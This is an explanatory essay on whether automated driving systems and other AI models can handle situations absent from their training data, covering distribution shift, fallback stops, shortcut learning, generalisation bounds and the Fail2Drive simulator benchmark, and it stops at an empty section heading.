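# Whether deployed AI systems can handle situations absent from their training data

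## What it means for a situation to be absent from the training data

An automated driving system (ADS) is the hardware and software that drives a vehicle without a human driver. Companies now run these systems in cars and trucks on public roads. Engineers write some of the software by hand, but much of it consists of models learned from examples, and no collection of examples covers everything that happens on roads. For instance, a driverless truck's transmission may fail in the middle lane of a busy highway. The engine still runs and the cameras show ordinary traffic, but the command to accelerate has no effect. If no training example included a truck that had lost drive, it is unclear what would lead the system to do the right thing. The same doubt applies to a flooded highway, a city whose traffic lights have all gone dark, and AI systems outside driving. Driving is the main case here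 because it has the fullest record.

### Training, generalisation and the long tail

A model contains a very large number of adjustable values. Training runs examples through the model, compares each output with the desired one, and changes the values to shrink the difference. For a driving model, an example might be a few seconds of camera images and what a skilled driver did next. Few deployed systems rely on training alone. Aurora, which develops driverless trucks, describes its approach in its *Driverless Safety Report 2025* (2025). Its engineers write firm rules, such as stopping at red lights, into the planning software, and within those rules the software learns from the behaviour of expert drivers.

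The training distribution is the range of situations the training examples came from, along with how often each occurs. Generalisation is correct behaviour on cases that were not among those examples. Some generalisation is routine. No two camera frames are identical, for example, so a self-driving car's model must generalise to drive at all. The dispute is about situations that are absent from the training distribution or extremely improbable under it, which researchers call out-of-distribution (OOD).

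In *Edge Cases and the Long Tail of Safety*, Koopman, who has worked on self-driving safety for about 30 years, imagines training data as two clusters of points, one from dry days and one from wet days. A damp road after the rain has stopped falls between the clusters, and a model might treat it arbitrarily as dry or as wet. A frozen or flooded road lies far from both, and the examples offer no basis for a response. Other events belong to the world that the data should represent but are too rare to turn up. A record of a million lottery tickets will probably contain no million-dollar prize, although such prizes exist and matter more than the small ones. Roads have a long tail of such events, a huge number that are each unlikely but whose combined risk is too large to ignore.

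### Three ways to be absent

In the simplest case, a situation is absent from the training data because something in it looks unfamiliar. *Out-of-distribution detection in 3D applications* (2025), a review of methods for detecting such inputs, gives the example of a kangaroo in front of a model trained on the usual objects of a city street. The kangaroo is new, but the correct response is to brake or steer around it, as the model has done many times for pedestrians and cars.

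A scene can also be new even when every object in it is familiar. Koopman's example uses a pedestrian, a pole and a stop sign, all of which any good training set contains. If the pole stands in the ground and someone is resting a hand on it, a vehicle should stop and then go. If a construction worker is holding the pole, the vehicle should stop and wait until the worker turns the sign to "slow". Unfamiliar combinations like this are often difficult because they demand unfamiliar behaviour. *Fail2Drive* (Gerstenecker, Geiger and Renz, 2026), a set of test routes in a driving simulator, tests both unfamiliar appearances and unfamiliar behaviour. Some routes replace pedestrians with animals, which changes only how the hazard looks. Others block the whole road with trucks, vans or hay bales. Trucks and vans are familiar, but the simulator's standard training data rarely contain the right response,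 which is to stop fully and wait.

The failed transmission fits neither description because it changes how the vehicle responds to a command, which engineers call a dynamics shift. *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021), standard J3016 of the engineering society SAE International, includes a milder case in which a faulty brake caliper makes the vehicle pull to the left whenever it brakes. The road looks the same, but the same braking command now moves the vehicle sideways.

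Wibowo, Santos and colleagues (2026), in *A Unified Taxonomy and Evaluation Framework for Distributional Shifts in Reinforcement Learning*, put the difference into mathematics. Reinforcement learning is training by trial and reward, and they describe one step of it as a joint probability over the state of the world *s*, the observation *o*, the action *a*, the next state *s′* and the reward *r*:

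p(s, o, a, s′, r) = p(s) · p(o | s) · p(a | s, o) · p(s′ | s, a) · p(r | s, a, s′)

Each factor can change while the others stay the same. A kangaroo on the road changes p(s), the mix of scenes the driver may face at the start of a run. A dirty lens changes p(o | s), how a given scene becomes an image. The dead transmission changes p(s′ | s, a), because the same command in the same state now has a different result. The formula has no separate factor for the fully blocked road, where sensors and physics work as usual but the correct action is new, so that case needs its own heading.

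The separation matters because success with one kind of absence is weak evidence of success with another. Wibowo and colleagues compared published benchmark results and ran three standard learning algorithms in small grid worlds. They found that the ranking of methods depended on which factor had shifted, and no method was best throughout. Grid worlds are very different from trucks, but the logical point does not depend on them. A model that copes with fog and strange animals has not shown that it can control a vehicle that no longer responds properly to its controls.

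A change in how the environment responds to an agent's actions can also be undetectable until the agent acts. Wibowo and colleagues construct a case in which an agent starts on the left 70% of the time and sees its true position through a camera. Later it starts on the left only 30% of the time, and someone has mirrored the camera. The image "left" appears 70% of the time in both arrangements, so the agent can't detect the change from the images alone until it moves and the view shifts the wrong way. Similarly, the evidence of a truck's dead transmission is the mismatch between a command and the motion that follows, which a single frame of highway traffic can't show.

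A vehicle can respond differently from those in the training data even when nothing is broken. Waabi, another developer of driverless trucks, reports that its software drove a truck model new to it, the Volvo VNL Autonomous, on highways and surface streets with no new driving data or further training. This is the company's account of its own product. A working truck is also an easier case than a failing one, because its behaviour is steady and engineers can study it before the first trip, whereas a transmission that fails at speed changes how the truck responds in the middle of a manoeuvre.

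Real situations often combine more than one kind of absence. *Learning Direct Control Policies with Flow Matching for Autonomous Driving* (2026) describes a driving model trained on urban streets, intersections and roundabouts and tested at up to 90 km/h. The model's overhead input image encodes speed as pixel values, so at those speeds it contained values the model had never received. Braking distances and steering sensitivity were also new to the model, and oncoming vehicles appeared and closed in faster within its 96-metre forward view. A failure under such conditions would not show which absence had caused it.

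### Absent, unimagined and out of bounds

People who argue about unexpected events tend to confuse three questions: whether the training data contained the situation, whether the designers ever thought of it, and whether the system was supposed to operate there at all. The third depends on the operational design domain (ODD), SAE International's term for the road, weather, time-of-day and traffic conditions that an automated driving system's makers designed it to handle. Aurora's launch plans for 2025, for instance, covered public roads in Texas, New Mexico and Arizona, speeds up to 75 mph, and sustained winds up to 25 mph.

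Hodge, Paterson and Habli (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems*, distinguish a system's operational design domain (ODD) from its training data using the example of a traffic-sign detector for the European market. A Chinese sign is outside the detector's ODD. A rare European sign that appears in only a few training images is inside the ODD but outside what the model has adequately learned. The model may also fail to recognise another European sign that was in the training data, because of the training settings its developers chose. A driver in Europe is entitled to expect the car to handle both European signs, regardless of why the model fails to recognise them.

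A truck whose transmission has just failed may still be on an approved road, in approved weather, at an approved speed. SAE International therefore lists a system failure and an exit from the ODD as separate reasons for a vehicle to abandon normal driving. Such failures are also foreseeable. Kodiak AI, which also builds driverless trucks, says it plans for major faults in advance because it is too late to work out a response once something has broken. The software may therefore contain a planned response to an event that appears in none of the driving model's training examples. When such a truck reaches the shoulder, that is good evidence that the whole system can handle the failure, but much weaker evidence that the learned model generalised.

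Safety engineers have a standard grid for sorting scenarios by whether the developers know of them and whether the system handles them safely. ISO 21448 (International Organization for Standardization, 2022) sets out this grid. The standard covers hazards that arise from shortcomings in a system's design when nothing has malfunctioned, as when a perception system misreads an unusual scene. Aurora gives an example for each of the grid's four areas.

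A disabled vehicle on the shoulder is known and safe, since Aurora's trucks pass one every day. Icy roads are known and unsafe. The system is not designed for ice, so Aurora does not send trucks out in those conditions. Aurora's hypothetical example of an unknown and unsafe situation is a truck carrying windmill blades, which the software tracks badly because its developer never considered such a load. Aurora says its own system has met such loads and can respond to them. A helicopter landing on the highway is unknown and safe. Aurora did not explicitly train its system to detect aircraft, but expects that a general ability to track objects of any type would let the truck steer round one.

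Both of the "unknown" examples are slightly paradoxical, because a scenario stops being unknown once someone at the company writes it down. Aurora concedes that unknown and unsafe scenarios are hard to think of. Developers try to reduce their number through brainstorming, track tests and simulation, and when they find one, they either fix the problem or keep the vehicle away from it. No one can count the scenarios that remain. The helicopter example is the most interesting of the four here because Aurora is plainly claiming that its system will generalise, though it words the claim as a prediction, not a test result.

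The grid does not sort scenarios by whether they appear in the training data. Its known side includes things no model has trained on, and its unknown side may include things that sit unnoticed in millions of hours of recordings. ISO 21448 also leaves out most of what happens to a truck when a component breaks. ISO assigns faults in electrical and electronic systems to a companion standard, ISO 26262, and Aurora handles mechanical failures in a separate functional safety process. The same grid could easily be applied to component failures, but a company's work under ISO 21448 is not in itself evidence of how its system handles them.

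### Two standards of handling

Whether a system "handles" a situation depends on what counts as success. For a self-driving car, one standard is doing what a good driver would do and, where possible, finishing the trip. The other is reaching a safe stop.

In SAE International's vocabulary, driving and performing the fallback are different abilities, and a system that has the first may lack the second. Fallback is the response to a system failure or to an exit from the operational design domain (ODD), the conditions the system was designed for. When an automated driving system performs the fallback, it aims to reach a minimal risk condition, "a stable, stopped condition" that reduces the risk of a crash when the trip cannot or should not continue. On SAE's scale of automation, which runs from level 0 to level 5, a level 3 system needs a person ready to take over, while a level 4 system must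 manage the fallback itself within a limited ODD. In the standard's example, a level 4 vehicle that suffers a system failure in a city centre turns on its hazard lights, moves to the shoulder, parks, and summons emergency help.

An MRC may be less reassuring than that example suggests, because SAE International also accepts a stop within the vehicle's current path of travel. A truck at rest in the middle lane of a highway is stable and stopped, but in a bad place. In this account, a "safe stop" therefore also requires the vehicle to end up somewhere that other traffic can reasonably cope with. Some failures, such as one that disables the ADS itself, make this impossible. The last resort is then a separate vehicle function that brings the vehicle to a controlled halt along its path.

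For the failed transmission, the two standards are nearly the same, since a good driver would also coast to the shoulder and call for help. They differ for the worker with the hand-held sign. A car that pulls over and parks there has harmed nobody, but a competent driver would wait for the sign to turn and then drive on. The stricter standard is limited to what a human driver could do. Even at level 5, where the system has no ODD limits of its own, SAE International does not expect it to complete a trip through a white-out snowstorm, a flood or glare ice that a human driver could not manage. It expects the vehicle to pull over and wait, for example.

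The weaker standard appeals to engineers because the same manoeuvre works for many different problems. A system can stop short of a helicopter without identifying it, as long as it detects that something is wrong, has enough working steering and braking to act, and finds a place to stop. A safe stop may still strand a passenger, so a company that reports the stop and a critic who points to the passenger can both be describing the same event accurately.

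### Why absence is hard to establish

Developers of deployed systems generally keep their training sets private, so outsiders can rarely check whether a given situation was in them. Records of what a system's vehicles have encountered on public roads are a poor substitute, because the system may also have been trained on staged or simulated situations. Aurora's trucks had never observed a person lying in the lane on public roads, so the company staged such scenes on a closed track to produce training data. It also trains its system on thousands of simulated variations of collision types catalogued by the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration, the US road-safety regulator.

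When a model is built on a large language or vision model, it is hard to show that a situation was absent from its training data. Its first round of training may cover much of the public web, which contains photographs of floods, written accounts of brake failure and, presumably, videos of helicopters on highways. Gerstenecker and colleagues bar entrants from training on their test scenarios but allow this general pretraining, because tracing what it contained is impractical. They chose rare scenarios that were unlikely to appear in real driving datasets, which is a reasonable precaution but doesn't prove that the models had never seen them. It is also debatable whether a written description of a failed transmission should count as an example of one. A model might learn from the description what a sensible driver does next without ever having linked a throttle command to a truck that fails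 to accelerate.

A system's failure in a situation does not prove that the situation was absent from its training data. The sign detector that Hodge and colleagues describe shows that a model can fail on material its training set contained. Koopman holds that, equipment defects aside, a mistake by an automated vehicle means by definition that it met something it was under-trained on. This rule is useful to an engineer deciding what to fix, because it stops a company from dismissing an incident as a freak event. But it is circular as a basis for measurement, because it treats every failure as evidence of absence, and it misses any success on something that was absent.

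Researchers can be more confident that a type of situation is absent from the training data when they choose the data themselves and hold that type back, as in the 90 km/h test, where the test scenes came from separate regions of the map. For a commercial system on a public road, an outside observer can usually say only that a situation was unlikely to be in the data, and how unlikely depends on what the company has simulated, staged or bought.

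## The theoretical case for and against generalising beyond the training data

The case for expecting a model to handle situations outside its training distribution rests on four premises. First, almost every input is new in its details, so handling new inputs is a model's normal work. Second, models can do this because they learn reusable features rather than only storing cases. Third, most situations that look new are familiar parts in a new arrangement. Fourth, broad pretraining on text and images supplies knowledge missing from a driving model's driving data. If all four hold, a driving model that meets a tree across the highway faces only a harder version of its normal task. Each premise is at least partly true, but each faces an objection that limits what it can support.

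### Almost every input is new

The strongest objection is that handling new camera frames from ordinary roads may be a different ability from handling an unfamiliar situation. People often express this by saying that models interpolate, filling in between their training examples, and get worse when they have to extrapolate beyond them. *Learning in High Dimension Always Amounts to Extrapolation* (Balestriero, Pesenti and LeCun, 2021) shows that, under an exact definition of the two terms, models working on high-dimensional data almost never interpolate.

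The definition treats each example as a point whose coordinates are its numbers, such as the brightness of each pixel. A new point x lies inside the convex hull of the training points x₁, …, x_N if it is a weighted average of them:

x = w₁x₁ + … + w_N x_N, where every wᵢ ≥ 0 and w₁ + … + w_N = 1

The convex hull of a set of points on a sheet of paper is the area inside a rubber band stretched around them. A model interpolates when a new point is inside or on the band and extrapolates when the point is outside.

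Ruis (2021), in *Learning in High Dimension Always Amounts to Extrapolation*, a plain-language explanation of the paper with the same title, shows why new points become less likely to fall inside the region enclosed by the training points as the number of dimensions grows. Suppose each coordinate can run from 0 to 3 and the training points are the corners of a square that covers the middle third in each direction. The square fills 1/9 of the area. The matching cube fills 1/27 of the volume, and in ten dimensions only one random point in 59,049 would land inside. More training points help, but the number required grows exponentially with the number of dimensions. For points drawn evenly from a ball in d dimensions, a 1988 theorem by Bárány and Füredi puts the threshold at about 2^(d/2)/d points. This is roughly 11 trillion points for 100 dimensions, and a greyscale image of 28 by 28 pixels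 has 784 dimensions.

Balestriero and colleagues found that even if real images fill only a small, orderly part of the space of possible images, this does little to bring new images inside the hull of the training images. Even a one-dimensional curve can wind through many dimensions, and the hull has to enclose all of them. Using a network's internal representation instead of raw pixels doesn't help either. They took a network trained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, and picked some of its 512 internal values at random. With 10 values, 90% of the test images fell inside the hull of the training images. With 20 the share was 26%, and with 30 it was 1%.

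Balestriero and colleagues conclude that deployed models extrapolate all the time, often very well, and that hull membership is therefore a poor guide to generalisation. This refutes the claim that neural networks can only fill in between stored examples, if "between" means inside the hull. But it does not show that they can handle new kinds of situation. The test images came from the same collections as the training images, and they lay outside the hull because nearly all new images do in so many dimensions, even ordinary ones.

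How far test images lie outside the convex hull of the training set matters more than whether they lie outside it. Yousefzadeh (2021), in *Deep Learning Generalization and the Convex Hull of Training Sets*, measured this distance for CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs. The farthest test image was about 3,500 units from the hull, while the hull was 13,621 units across and two training images were on average 4,838 units apart. Random points would have been much farther away. Yousefzadeh therefore distinguishes moderate extrapolation within the scope of the training set from extrapolation beyond that scope. A model trained to recognise shoes will not find tumours in a liver scan, and one trained on CIFAR-10 may confidently label a handwritten digit as a cat.

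An image can also lie inside the hull without being realistic. Averaging a photograph of an empty lane with one of a truck in that lane produces a half-transparent truck, which is inside the hull but resembles nothing on any road. So the premise is true, but it establishes little about whether a system can handle kangaroos or floods, and much of the disagreement over the word "extrapolation" is, as Ruis suspects, about definitions.

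### Reusable features and shortcuts

Large networks can memorise their training data. Yousefzadeh notes that they can reach perfect accuracy on training images even when the labels are random. But properly trained networks also classify new photographs well, which they could not do by memorisation alone. They must have learned something reusable, though it may not be what their developers wanted them to learn.

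*Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) uses a toy problem to show how a network can learn an unintended rule that fits its training data. A small network was trained to tell pictures of stars from pictures of moons. In the training pictures, stars always appeared at the top right or bottom left, and moons at the top left or bottom right. At least three rules fit these pictures: go by shape, count the white pixels (the moons are smaller), or go by position. Nothing in the pictures indicated that shape was the intended rule, and the network learned position. It did very well on new pictures with the same arrangement but fell to random guessing when the shapes moved.

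A shortcut, in this sense, is a rule that works on test data drawn from the training distribution but fails when conditions change. Image classifiers have recognised cows partly by the grass around them and failed when the cow stood on a beach. A system for detecting pneumonia in X-rays learned to identify the hospital, in some cases from a metal token visible on the scan, and combined this with how common pneumonia was there. It scored reasonably well without learning much about pneumonia, then did badly on scans from new hospitals. A driving model could in principle make the same kind of mistake, for example by slowing down whenever the cars around it slow down. This would look like good hazard detection until the model encountered a hazard on an empty road.

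Geirhos and colleagues argue that more data doesn't reliably remove the problem, because large collections have systematic patterns of their own. A model's design can block a shortcut, but someone has to know which one to block. For example, a convolutional network could not have taken the position shortcut, because it applies the same pattern detectors at every position in an image. Animals also take shortcuts, such as rats that seemed to navigate a maze by colour but were smelling the paint.

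Training may also leave the choice between rules to chance. D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, call a training process underspecified when it can produce many models that score equally well on familiar data but behave differently elsewhere. In their simplest example, early case counts in an epidemic show only the growth rate, which is the transmission rate minus one divided by the length of infection in days. A transmission rate of 0.5 a day with a five-day infection gives a growth rate of 0.3, and so does a rate of 0.4 with a ten-day infection. Both pairs fit the early data, but pairs like these can predict peaks that differ by orders of magnitude.

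The same thing happens in large networks. D'Amour and colleagues trained 50 copies of a standard image classifier that differed only in the random seed, which sets the network's starting values and the order of the training examples. On ordinary ImageNet photographs the copies averaged 75.9% accuracy, with a standard deviation of 0.1 percentage points. On heavily pixelated versions the average fell to 19.7% and the standard deviation rose to 2.4 points. A copy's score on ordinary photographs barely predicted its score on distorted ones. A larger model pretrained on far more images scored 55.5% on the pixelated photographs, but its copies still diverged on low-contrast images, with a standard deviation of 1.9 points compared with 0.1 on ordinary ones.

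They found a similar pattern in ten copies of a model that detects diabetic eye disease. The copies performed alike on the camera types in the training data but differed more from one another on a type absent from that data.

A driving model's good score on ordinary roads therefore cannot by itself show how it will behave in a flood. This also suggests that a retrained version with the same score might behave differently in situations neither was tested on. But a model with the right rule may well be among the models with equal scores. Developers can look for it with tests that deliberately change the conditions, and D'Amour and colleagues found reason to think that choosing it need not reduce accuracy on familiar data.

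### Familiar parts in new combinations

If a model has learned the right features, it should need far fewer examples than there are situations. Twenty yes-or-no features of a scene can combine in more than a million ways, and a model that has learned what each feature contributes may handle nearly all of those combinations without having trained on them. A mattress in the lane, for example, is an object of roughly known size in the vehicle's path, and that may be all a driver needs to know. Aurora relies on this reasoning when it expects that its trucks would steer round a landed helicopter.

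But the parts do not always contribute separately. In Koopman's example of the hand-held stop sign, every part is familiar but the combination changes what the vehicle must do. Koopman considers the number of such context-dependent combinations infinite for practical purposes. Many will be harmless, since most of the million combinations above would call for ordinary driving. The premise fails for the minority in which the meaning of one part depends on another, and there is no list of these combinations.

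New combinations can also expose shortcuts. A classifier that relied on grass to recognise cows fails when it sees a cow on a beach, even though both cows and beaches are familiar. So the argument from recombination holds only to the extent that the model has learned the right features. Some situations also contain an element that is absent from the training data. A driving model with no experience of losing drive can't work out the right response to a dead transmission by combining what it learned from working trucks and ordinary traffic, although it may well have learned parts of the manoeuvre that follows, such as changing lanes and stopping on a shoulder.

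### What pretraining adds

Pretraining, the first round of training on broad data from the web, could teach a driving system about things that few driving datasets contain, such as sinkholes. Ilya Sutskever, who founded the AI company Safe Superintelligence after leaving OpenAI, told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel in November 2025 that pretraining data is something like the whole world as people have projected it onto text (*We're moving from the age of scaling to the age of research*).

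Patel raised the main objection in the same interview, suggesting that pretraining might give a model the equivalent of 10,000 hours of practice because the relevant problems are already somewhere in the data. The model might then cover many problems without generalising much. Sutskever agreed that it is very hard to work out how a model relies on its pretraining data, and wondered whether a given mistake might occur because those data contained few relevant examples.

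It hardly matters to a passenger whether a car stops at a sinkhole because its training data covered sinkholes or because it reasoned about the danger, but it matters for predicting how the car will handle other situations. If the car relied on coverage, its success shouldn't extend to situations the data doesn't cover, and nobody outside the developer can say which those are. Text and photographs are also likely to be a better guide to floods than to how hard a particular 36-tonne truck will pull to the left when one brake caliper sticks.

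### A ceiling on the error

These arguments are about whether a model will generalise. Learning theory also offers a limit on how badly it can do. Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2010), in *A theory of learning from different domains*, considered a model h that answers a yes-or-no question. It learns from examples in a source domain, such as dry roads, and then has to work in a target domain, such as wet ones. They proved that

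ε_T(h) ≤ ε_S(h) + ½ d(S, T) + λ

Here ε_S(h) and ε_T(h) are the model's error rates in the source and target domains. The divergence d(S, T) measures how much the inputs differ between the two domains, relative to the class of models under consideration. Any two models in the class disagree at some rate on source inputs and at some rate on target inputs. The divergence is twice the largest gap between those two rates, over all pairs of models, so it lies between 0 and 2. The last term, λ, is the smallest sum of source and target error rates that any single model in the class can achieve.

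Suppose, for illustration, that the trained model errs on 1% of dry-road inputs, the divergence is 0.3, and the best single model has a combined error of 2%. The ceiling on the wet-road error is then 1% + 15% + 2% = 18%.

The same numbers illustrate the proof. Suppose the best single model is wrong on 1% of inputs in each domain. It and the trained model can disagree on at most 2% of dry-road inputs, because at least one of them must be wrong whenever they disagree. The divergence limits the increase in disagreement on wet roads to 15 points, for a total of at most 17%. The best single model is wrong on 1% of wet-road inputs, so the trained model can be wrong on at most 18%.

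This figure is a ceiling, so the real error could be 18% or it could be 1%. If the divergence were 1.0, the ceiling would rise to 53%, which is higher than the error rate from tossing a coin, and the theorem would offer no useful assurance.

Ben-David and colleagues show that engineers can estimate the divergence from inputs without knowing the correct answers. Roughly, they train a second model to tell source inputs from target inputs, and if it can't, the divergence is small. But estimating from a finite sample adds a correction that grows with the flexibility of the models. For a class of models with a VC dimension (a standard measure of flexibility) of one million, and a million inputs from each domain, the correction alone is more than 20, even though an error rate can't exceed 1. The theorem therefore helps explain what generalisation depends on, but it can't be used to certify a large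 driving network.

The more basic problem is missing data. Estimating λ requires correct answers from the target domain, and estimating the divergence requires at least some inputs from it. Neither exists for a situation nobody has recorded. Engineers can stage or simulate the situation to get them, but they could then train on those examples too, which would put the situation in the training data.

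Average error can also obscure failures in rare situations. Suppose one input in 10,000 comes from a kind of situation absent from the training data, and everything else is as before. Half the divergence between the old mixture and the new one is then at most 0.01 percentage points, so the ceiling on average error barely rises, even if the model gets every new input wrong. The roboticist Rodney Brooks made this point in *AGI Has Been Delayed* in 2019. When a reader offered a ride in a Tesla on Autopilot to show how far the technology had come, Brooks answered that "average case performance does not include edge case performance".

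### When the right action changes

The same formula shows why a dynamics shift can be worse than an unfamiliar appearance. A kangaroo changes the inputs, but braking is the right response to both kangaroos and pedestrians. A single model can be correct about both, so λ stays small. The risk comes from the divergence, which more varied training images can reduce.

Now suppose a driving model receives only the view ahead and the truck's speed. The highway is clear and the truck is going slower than it should. The right action is to accelerate if the truck works properly, but to signal and coast to the shoulder if its transmission is dead. The inputs can be identical in both cases, which makes the divergence zero even though the correct actions differ. If the correct actions differ for 40% of views, any model must be wrong about those views in one truck or the other, so λ is at least 40%.

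The error also has a lower bound. A model that is right about 99% of the healthy truck's views must be wrong about at least 39% of the broken truck's, because where the two trucks require different answers, being right for one means being wrong for the other. Doing well on the training distribution therefore causes the failure. No number of additional road images will help while the model's inputs leave out whether the truck is healthy or broken.

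The remedy is to also give the model its recent commands and the motion that followed, so that the two trucks no longer look the same. One model can then be right about both, and λ can fall. The divergence rises, because a healthy truck rarely or never fails to accelerate after a throttle command. This is a good exchange, since training on simulated failures can bring the divergence down again, or engineers can write a separate check for a mismatch between command and motion that bypasses the learned model.

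Tian (2024), in lecture notes on this family of results, gives a version of the bound with one term for "covariate shift", where the inputs have changed, and another for "posterior drift", where the right answer for the same input has changed. Ben-David and colleagues also give a preliminary bound with a separate term for changed answers, which they expect to be small in practice. That is reasonable for their own examples, which include spam filters and judging whether a review is favourable, because people mostly agree on what spam is. It is not reasonable for a vehicle that has just broken, because the right response to the same input may have changed.

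Driving also departs from the theory because each action affects what the system encounters next, whereas the theorem covers separate yes-or-no answers. A slightly wrong steering command puts the vehicle in a slightly unusual position, where the next command is more likely to be wrong. An error rate that would be tolerable in a spam filter can therefore be much more serious on a highway.

### The public dispute

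In *Face it, self-driving cars still haven't earned their stripes* (August 2023), Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and long-standing critic of deep learning, argues that edge cases remain unsolved after a hundred billion dollars of investment. He quotes a 2016 interview in which he said that people who meet a parade for the first time can reason that there is a crowd and they should wait, but "the systems are just memorizing things". He said the systems' performance depends on how similar the new data are to the training data.

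The claim that performance depends on similarity to the training data is better supported than the claim that networks are "just memorizing". The divergence term expresses roughly the same dependence on similarity. Memorization is hard to reconcile with networks' ability to classify photographs they have never seen, and shortcut learning better describes their failures. Marcus acknowledged in 2023 that snow and rain, two of his examples from 2016, had become less of a problem. This would be expected if developers were broadening the training data, but it doesn't resolve his main objection that there is always something new.

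Brooks has changed his view further, at least about the business. Brooks (2026), in *Predictions Scorecard, 2026 January 01*, writes that Waymo, the robotaxi company owned by Google's parent, "looks to have a shot at succeeding", and that whether such services make money will depend on how often humans intervene. In mid-2026, in *House Cleaning My January 1, 2018 Predictions*, Brooks still refused to call Waymo's service the driverless taxi that companies had promised. Three groups of people support the cars: agents whom passengers can call, remote staff who can tell a car to ignore a dead traffic light, and gig workers who go and shut a door that someone left open. This claim is more about whole systems than about learned models, and it implies that a car's success in a strange situation is weak evidence of generalisation unless one knows whether a person helped.

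Two participants in an online forum debated the same issue in October 2025. One said that cars using approaches that supposedly "can't deal with novelty" already drive far more safely than people. The other replied that a parked car is perfectly safe, and that robotaxis operate only in selected areas, with support from remote staff and from engineers who write special rules for particular places. This participant argued that the technology would have spread much further if it could really do the job.

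Neither argument settles the matter. A system could have a low crash rate because it avoids, or stops for, most of what it doesn't understand, which may be a good way to run a taxi service. Slow commercial growth could reflect the cost of vehicles or of mapping a city as easily as an inability to handle surprises. The sceptical participant also reasoned that if such methods struggle with something as routine as driving, they will struggle more with science or management. That assumes that what is harder for people is also harder for machines, but in the Sutskever interview, Patel took it for granted that models already beat the average person at mathematics and coding.

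Sutskever nonetheless said there that models "generalize dramatically worse than people", and called this obvious. His example was a teenager who learns to drive in about ten hours. He granted that evolution may explain much of this case, because it has equipped people with excellent vision and movement. A five-year-old who likes cars, he said, can probably already recognise them well enough to drive. But people also learn quickly and reliably in mathematics and programming, for which evolution can hardly have prepared them, so he suspects that they have a better way of learning and thinks machines could have it too.

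Learning a skill from little data is a different ability from acting sensibly in a situation absent from the data, though the comparison involves both. A robotaxi fleet can be very poor at learning from little data and still cover an enormous range of situations, because it can gather more driving experience than any person ever will. The teenager's ten hours also follow about sixteen years of watching objects move, fall and collide. Sutskever was judging the models of late 2025, and he argued from everyday observation, without measurements.

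Koopman (2026) describes how drivers cope with situations they have never encountered. Sometimes they understand the world well enough to predict correctly beyond their experience. Sometimes they only sense that something is wrong and slow down to give themselves time to think. The second skill is a more modest target for a machine because it doesn't require knowing the right answer. But the machine still has to detect that a situation is beyond its competence, which the model that mistook a handwritten digit for a cat failed to do.

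## Experiments that put driving models in unseen situations

Researchers can use a simulator to test a driving model on situations they know were missing from its training data. Gerstenecker and colleagues did this in April 2026 with Fail2Drive, the set of test routes introduced earlier. It runs in CARLA, the open-source simulator used in most academic research on driving models. Earlier CARLA benchmarks typically tested models on scenarios they had trained on, with the same few obstacles, so a model could score well by memorising them.

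### How the paired routes work

Fail2Drive has 100 pairs of short routes, which average 219 metres in length. The two routes in a pair share a stretch of road, a starting point and traffic. One is ordinary CARLA driving, and the other adds or changes a single element. For example, a pedestrian crosses the road on the first route, and an animal crosses at the same place on the second. The new elements fall into 17 scenario classes.

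If a model hits an animal, it might have crashed there anyway because of a sharp bend or a badly placed car. But if it brakes for a pedestrian in the same scene, the bend and the traffic can't explain the difference. Over many such pairs, the difference between the two sets of scores estimates how much the new element lowers the model's score.

The comparison isolates the effect of novelty less well when a scenario demands new behaviour. A blocked road is compared with the same road when it is clear, so the difference in performance also includes the difficulty of handling any hazard, even a familiar one.

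Three numbers summarise how well a model drives. The driving score (DS) is the percentage of the route that the car completes, multiplied by a penalty for each infraction. If a collision carries a penalty factor of 0.6, a car that finishes the route but hits something on the way scores 60. The success rate (SR) is the share of routes that the car completes in time and without an infraction. The harmonic mean (HM) combines the two:

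HM = 2 × DS × SR / (DS + SR)

It is closer to the lower of the two numbers, and it is zero for a model that succeeds on no routes, no matter how far the car drove.

In every Fail2Drive scenario, the throttle, brakes and steering respond as they did in training, so the results provide no evidence about how the models would handle a dead transmission or any other change in how the car responds to its controls. The models are research models without the fallback systems and remote staff that support commercial vehicles, and CARLA's graphics and physics are only roughly realistic. Gerstenecker and colleagues claim only that robustness in CARLA is necessary for robustness on real roads, not that it is sufficient. Even that claim is debatable, since a system trained on real roads could fail in CARLA because simulated images differ from real ones.

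### What happened to the scores

Gerstenecker and colleagues tested seven learned models and a rule-based driver, which they call the expert. They ran each one three times and averaged the results.

| Driver | What it receives | Success on familiar routes | Success on unseen routes | Relative change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TCP | One camera | 39.1% | 31.4% | −19.7% |
| UniAD | Six cameras | 36.3% | 27.6% | −24.0% |
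| Orion (uses a language model) | Six cameras | 52.0% | 46.0% | −11.5% |
| HiP-AD | Six cameras | 70.7% | 56.7% | −19.8% |
| SimLingo (uses a language model) | One camera | 79.3% | 55.0% | −30.6% |
| TransFuser++ | Camera and lidar | 78.5% | 61.1% | −22.2% |
| PlanT 2.0 | True positions of objects | 85.0% | 58.0% | −31.8% |
| Rule-based expert | True state of the simulator | 97.0% | 95.3% | −1.8% |

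Every learned model did worse on the unseen routes. Success rates fell by an average of 22.8% in relative terms, and the average success rate of the seven models fell from about 63% to 48%.

A small drop in score does not necessarily mean a model is robust. TCP's driving score fell by only 0.8%, but it was just 24.7 on the familiar routes, so it had little room to fall. Gerstenecker and colleagues therefore limited their closer analysis to the four models with a harmonic mean above 70 on familiar routes: HiP-AD, SimLingo, TransFuser++ and PlanT 2.0.

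For these four, the size of the fall depended on what the situation required. The harmonic mean fell by an average of 7.2% when the car only had to slow down or stop for something unfamiliar, such as an animal, and by 33.6% when it had to steer round an unfamiliar obstacle. It fell by 53.6% when the car needed behaviour that CARLA's training data rarely show, such as waiting at a blocked road, although the empty partner routes probably inflate this last figure. The models also coped fairly well with irrelevant objects, such as a construction site in the next lane, with an average fall of about 4%.

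This pattern fits the theoretical distinction between new inputs and new correct actions. Braking transferred fairly well, though tests with animals showed some limits. TransFuser++ and HiP-AD were more likely to respond correctly to deer and zebras than to pigs and crocodiles, and HiP-AD sometimes drew its "pedestrian" box around an animal's legs.

Steering around an obstacle is harder to transfer. One class of scenario put large, unfamiliar objects in the lane, in plain view of both the camera and lidar (a laser scanner that measures distances). The four models' harmonic means in these scenarios ranged from 11 to 23. Many of the new obstacles came from the same source as CARLA's standard objects, so a change in graphical style is unlikely to be the main reason for the low scores.

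### A wall, a blocked road and a construction site

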